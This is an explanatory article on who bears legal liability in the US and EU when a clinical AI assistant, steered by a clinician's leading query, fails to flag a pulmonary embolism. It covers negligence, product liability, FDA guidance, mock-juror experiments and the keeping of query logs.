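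A lawyer could also argue that asking the leading question was itself negligent. This would be difficult today because clinicians have no established professional practice of asking neutral questions first. It could become easier if medical schools and hospitals start to teach that practice as routine.

### The claim against the hospital

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if the clinician is an employee and was negligent, the family may not have to prove that the hospital itself did anything wrong. The hospital's liability for the clinician's negligence is less certain if the clinician is an independent contractor, as some hospital doctors are.

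The family can also claim that the hospital was negligent in choosing the assistant, training staff or supervising how they used it. Suing a hospital over its handling of software has some precedent. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had harmed patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope.

With an assistant, the family would probably ask whether the hospital had ever tested how leading phrasing affected the answers. If a paired-prompt test had shown that such phrasing often made the assistant omit embolism, and the hospital had neither warned its staff nor changed the product, the result would be damaging evidence. If a hospital avoided testing for fear of creating such evidence, a lawyer could still argue that it should have known about the problem from published experiments.

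The hospital's contract with the developer may decide who ultimately pays. Mello and Guha suggest that developers could agree to pay for errors in the model's output, and hospitals for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. A case about wording could fall under either heading, because the hospital would call the endorsement of heart failure an output error and the developer would call the slanted query misuse. A contract could prevent this dispute by listing suspected diagnoses, hedges and common abbreviations as expected input.

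The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move more of the responsibility away from doctors. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA is also asking for laws that protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and that make hospitals responsible for harmful errors by products they require staff to use (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). These proposals are not current law, and even if legislators adopted them, lawyers would still have to argue over whether asking a leading question counts as using the product as intended.

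### The claim against the developer

In the US, a patient's family faces several obstacles in suing a software developer. Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to software because it isn't a tangible object. Most states also require the plaintiff to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle when they can show that the software made an error but not how or why.

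A paired-prompt test could help the family with that last problem. If the assistant raises embolism when it receives the findings alone but drops it when the clinician adds "likely CHF exacerbation again", the family can point to a specific flaw. They could argue that a safer design would have the assistant answer first without the clinician's hypothesis. The developer could reply that nobody has yet shown this design improves patient care.

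The dispute over foreseeability is likely to favour the clinician. A developer that sells to doctors has to expect them to name the diseases they suspect, and its records probably contain many such queries. A warning to ask neutral questions would help the developer, but it would also show that the developer knew about the problem. The developer's better argument is that the clinician asked about a dose and gave no sign of wanting to hear about other causes.

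The developer's licence may protect it from liability in some states. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer because the licence left final decisions to the physicians and the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. Other courts have let negligence claims against medical software developers go ahead. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was describing a trend across AI generally, so his comment doesn't establish whether the licence would block a family's claim in Alabama.

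### Would a neutral question have saved him?

Even if the assistant was badly designed, the family has to show that the flaw caused the death. Suppose an expert reruns both queries many times, and the assistant raises embolism in 70% of answers to the neutral version and 40% to the clinician's version. US civil courts generally ask whether the flaw more likely than not caused the harm.

The family's lawyer would stress the 70%, because it means that a neutral query would probably have produced a warning. The developer's lawyer could point out that the neutral query would also have missed the clot 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the clinician's query. By that reckoning, the wording accounts for only

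$$\frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.60} = 50\%$$

of the missed warnings, which is not more likely than not. The first figure is the chance that a fresh neutral query would have raised embolism. The second is the share of misses that would disappear if every query were neutral. It isn't obvious which of the two a court should use.

A warning would have saved the man only if the clinician had also acted on it and treatment had started in time. If each of these had an 80% chance, then even with the more favourable first figure of 70%, the chance that a neutral query would have saved him is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 45%, which is less than half although each step was likely.

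The claim against the clinician is simpler. If a competent doctor would have tested for a clot regardless of the assistant's answer, the family needs to prove only that prompt testing and treatment would probably have saved the patient. The invented numbers illustrate why a claim against the clinician may be easier to win than one against the developer, even when the assistant's answer was clearly poor.

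### New product liability rules in Europe

The family would have a stronger claim against the developer under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of its intended users, so the family could argue that an assistant for doctors should handle the way doctors write.

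Several of the developer's US defences would be much weaker:

| Developer's argument | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| The clinician's query contributed to the death | If the product was defective, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the family |
| The licence leaves all decisions to clinicians | A contract can't limit or exclude liability to the injured person |
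| The family can't explain how the model failed | A court must presume a defect or a causal link if proof is excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely |
| Nobody could have known about the flaw | This is still a defence, but the developer must prove that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover it |

The first row removes only part of the argument about wording. The developer can still deny that the product was defective, or argue that the clinician's decision alone caused the death. National law may also let it recover some of the money from the clinician or hospital. The last defence would be hard to use for a new product, given the published experiments on steering.

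Under the directive, a hospital that retrains an open model on its own notes, or adds its own software to rewrite queries, might be liable as a manufacturer. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Courts have yet to decide how much modification counts as substantial.

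An assistant already on the market before the deadline presumably stays under the older rules at first. Since developers update these products constantly, lawyers will probably argue over when an updated assistant becomes a new product. National law still governs malpractice claims against the clinician.

### What the clinician must be able to review

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices. By law, software for health professionals can fall outside the device rules if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

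The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from January, explains how a developer can meet this criterion. The FDA advises developers to identify the inputs behind a recommendation, tell the clinician about missing, corrupted or unexpected data, and base recommendations on inputs that don't omit material information.

Silently rewriting a clinician's query is hard to reconcile with these recommendations. If the software removes the mention of a knee replacement before the query reaches the model, the clinician can't tell that the answer is based on incomplete facts. If the software leaves the query unchanged, the clinician at least knows what the model received. But an answer that treats "likely CHF exacerbation" as established could still mislead, so the assistant should state that it is assuming the diagnosis.

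The FDA also excludes software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions from this exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It warns that urgency increases automation bias. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings. Treating a breathless man with an oxygen saturation of 90% would surely count. A developer could label its assistant for non-urgent use and then blame the clinician for consulting it in an emergency. The clinician could reply that a product on every doctor's phone will inevitably be used in emergencies.

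The FDA's categories determine which products it oversees, so a developer doesn't become liable to a patient just because its assistant fails the fourth criterion. Staying outside the device rules can also put the developer at a disadvantage. Mello and Guha explain that federal law blocks some state injury claims over certain devices that the FDA has cleared, and the developer of an assistant that never went through that process couldn't use this defence. The rules may change, because the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled medical devices need a new framework.

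### Three versions of the same case

The arguments about blame depend on what the software did with the query. The following table compares these arguments for an assistant that missed the embolism. In the second and third columns, the rewriting software also removed the mention of the knee replacement from the query.

| | Query left as written | Rewritten silently | Rewritten with the clinician's approval |
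|---|---|---|---|
| In the clinician's favour | The query included the operation and used ordinary clinical language | The clinician supplied the key fact and never saw it disappear | The clinician had little time and trusted the software to keep the facts |
| Against the clinician | The query asked about a dose and assumed the diagnosis | The clinician still had to consider a clot | The clinician approved a text with an obvious omission |
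| In the developer's favour | The software passed on exactly what the clinician wrote | The clinician made the final decision | The clinician had a chance to correct the text |
| Against the developer | Leading phrasing was foreseeable | The software removed the main clue | People foreseeably approve tidy text without reading it closely |
| Question for the hospital | Did it test the assistant and train its staff? | Did it know that the product changed queries? | Did staff have time to check the text? |

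These are all arguments, not rulings. The closest precedent for the silent version may be *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which physicians wrongly believed they had scheduled a medication. Mello and Guha report that the court upheld the claim that the software's user interface was defective. A clinician who thinks the model has read about the knee replacement is in a similar position, because the screen gives a false impression of what the software has done. The AMA has raised a related problem, in which an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete results or an outdated diagnosis and the physician can't verify the inputs.

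Silent rewriting could also help the clinician. If the software removed the suspected diagnosis but kept all the findings, and the assistant still missed the clot, the clinician's opinion can't have steered the answer, and the developer would lose its best argument.

When a clinician approves a rewrite, some of the blame moves back to the clinician, which gives developers a reason to prefer an approval button whether or not it makes patients safer. A court might give that approval less weight if the developer's records showed that clinicians usually approved rewrites within a second or two.

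### What mock jurors make of the AI's opinion

In the US, a lay jury would often decide whether the clinician acted reasonably. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give the following results for the brain bleed:

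| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had found the abnormality. In that version of the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient.

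It's reasonable to blame a doctor somewhat less when an independent reader missed the same abnormality, because it may have been hard to see. In the running example, though, the assistant had read the clinician's diagnosis before agreeing with it, so its agreement is much weaker evidence that the case was hard. A jury that saw only the answer might be too lenient, and the family's lawyer would want jurors to see the query as well. The experiment didn't test how jurors respond when they learn that the doctor had suggested the answer to the AI.

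These results also point to a legal risk in the safer interface designs. Suppose the assistant shows one answer with the clinician's hypothesis and one without it, and only the second mentions embolism. If the clinician ignores that answer and the patient dies, the clinician would be in the same position as the radiologist who overruled a correct AI. Doctors might respond by ordering a scan whenever either answer mentions embolism. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment, has raised a similar concern about defensive medicine. Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told the AI's error rate, so a record of how often the assistant raises false alarms could protect a doctor who had good reason to overrule it.

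Tacconelli and colleagues tested a treatment decision instead of a missed finding. They repeated Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's 2021 experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and added German participants because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. A fictional doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose, which was either standard or nonstandard, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision:

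| | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. That finding may not protect the clinician in the running example, because everyone in the experiment knew that the patient had ovarian cancer, whereas here the diagnosis is in dispute. A higher diuretic dose is standard treatment for worsening heart failure, but the family argues that the clinician should have questioned that diagnosis.

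Both experiments used short written cases, without cross-examination or discussion among jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the US participants because they had not finished the survey or had failed attention checks. The direction of the results is more useful than the exact percentages, especially for a case about a written conversation with an assistant.

The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions may matter to jurors too. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the mistake and the harm were the same in each scenario. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had reviewed it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State notes that the study didn't explore the reasons, but jurors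 may have seen the extra review as a sign of care. An interface that records the clinician's view before showing any AI output would create similar evidence, though it would help the clinician less if the record showed that they never considered a clot.

### The query log as evidence

The log might be the best evidence of what the clinician knew. In the running example, the query proves that the clinician knew about the knee replacement, the fast pulse and the low oxygen, and the log records when. The family can use this against the clinician, who can't claim to have missed the operation in the chart, and the clinician can use it against the developer, because the assistant had the key facts and failed to use them.

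A leading question does not prove that the clinician overlooked other diagnoses. A clinician who typed "likely CHF exacerbation again" may have already ruled out a clot, or may have intended to order a scan anyway. People type what they want help with, not everything they are thinking. A juror who knows that the patient died of a clot could easily read the phrase as careless, although it would have looked sensible if the patient had recovered.

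More than one party may have a copy of the clinician's question. The *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence analysed questions from a period of two and a half years, so at least one developer has kept queries or data from them for that long. A hospital may have its own log if it runs the assistant through its own systems. If a doctor uses a personal account, the hospital may have no record. This could be common, since many of the hospitalists surveyed by Bagla et al. used AI without oversight.

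In the EU, a family with a plausible claim over a defective product can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. If a developer has deleted the log, the parties might dispute whether the same presumption applies.

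In the US, parties to a civil case can generally demand relevant records from each other before trial. A clinician's query about the patient would normally seem relevant, but a developer might resist handing over the assistant's hidden instructions, and queries about other patients would raise privacy objections.

To reconstruct what happened by rerunning the query, an expert needs the clinician's original wording, the text that reached the model, the developer's instructions, any retrieved documents or chart notes, and the exact version of the model. If the developer has withdrawn that version, testing its successor may reveal little about the answer the clinician received. Even with everything preserved, a single rerun would prove little because the same model can give different answers to the same input.

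### What to record

The clinician's note should explain the medical decision, with or without AI. In the running example, a useful entry would be:

> Breathless since this morning. HR 112, sats 90% on room air, knee replacement 3 weeks ago. CHF exacerbation possible, but so is PE given recent surgery and tachycardia. Testing for PE before changing diuretic dose. Consulted AI assistant after this assessment.

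"PE" means pulmonary embolism, and tachycardia is a fast heart rate. The note takes less than a minute to write and records the clinician's reasoning before the assistant could influence it. If the assistant then raises a serious condition that the clinician decides not to pursue, the clinician should add the reason, preferably a finding from this patient. "AI agreed" is not a useful reason. Clinicians should write these notes at the time and never edit them to fit a later outcome.

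The hospital should keep the original query, any rewritten version, a record of who approved it, and the answer as it appeared on screen. It should also record the model version and the material the software added, or require the developer to keep them and provide them on request. The same file should include dated results from the hospital's paired-prompt tests, what it did about any problems, training records, and the contract's terms on expected input.

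How long to keep the logs depends on local law. Under the EU directive, people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the overall limit is normally ten years. A log deleted after 30 days would be gone long before most claims begin. But the logs contain sensitive patient information, so the hospital should restrict access to them and set a date for deleting them.
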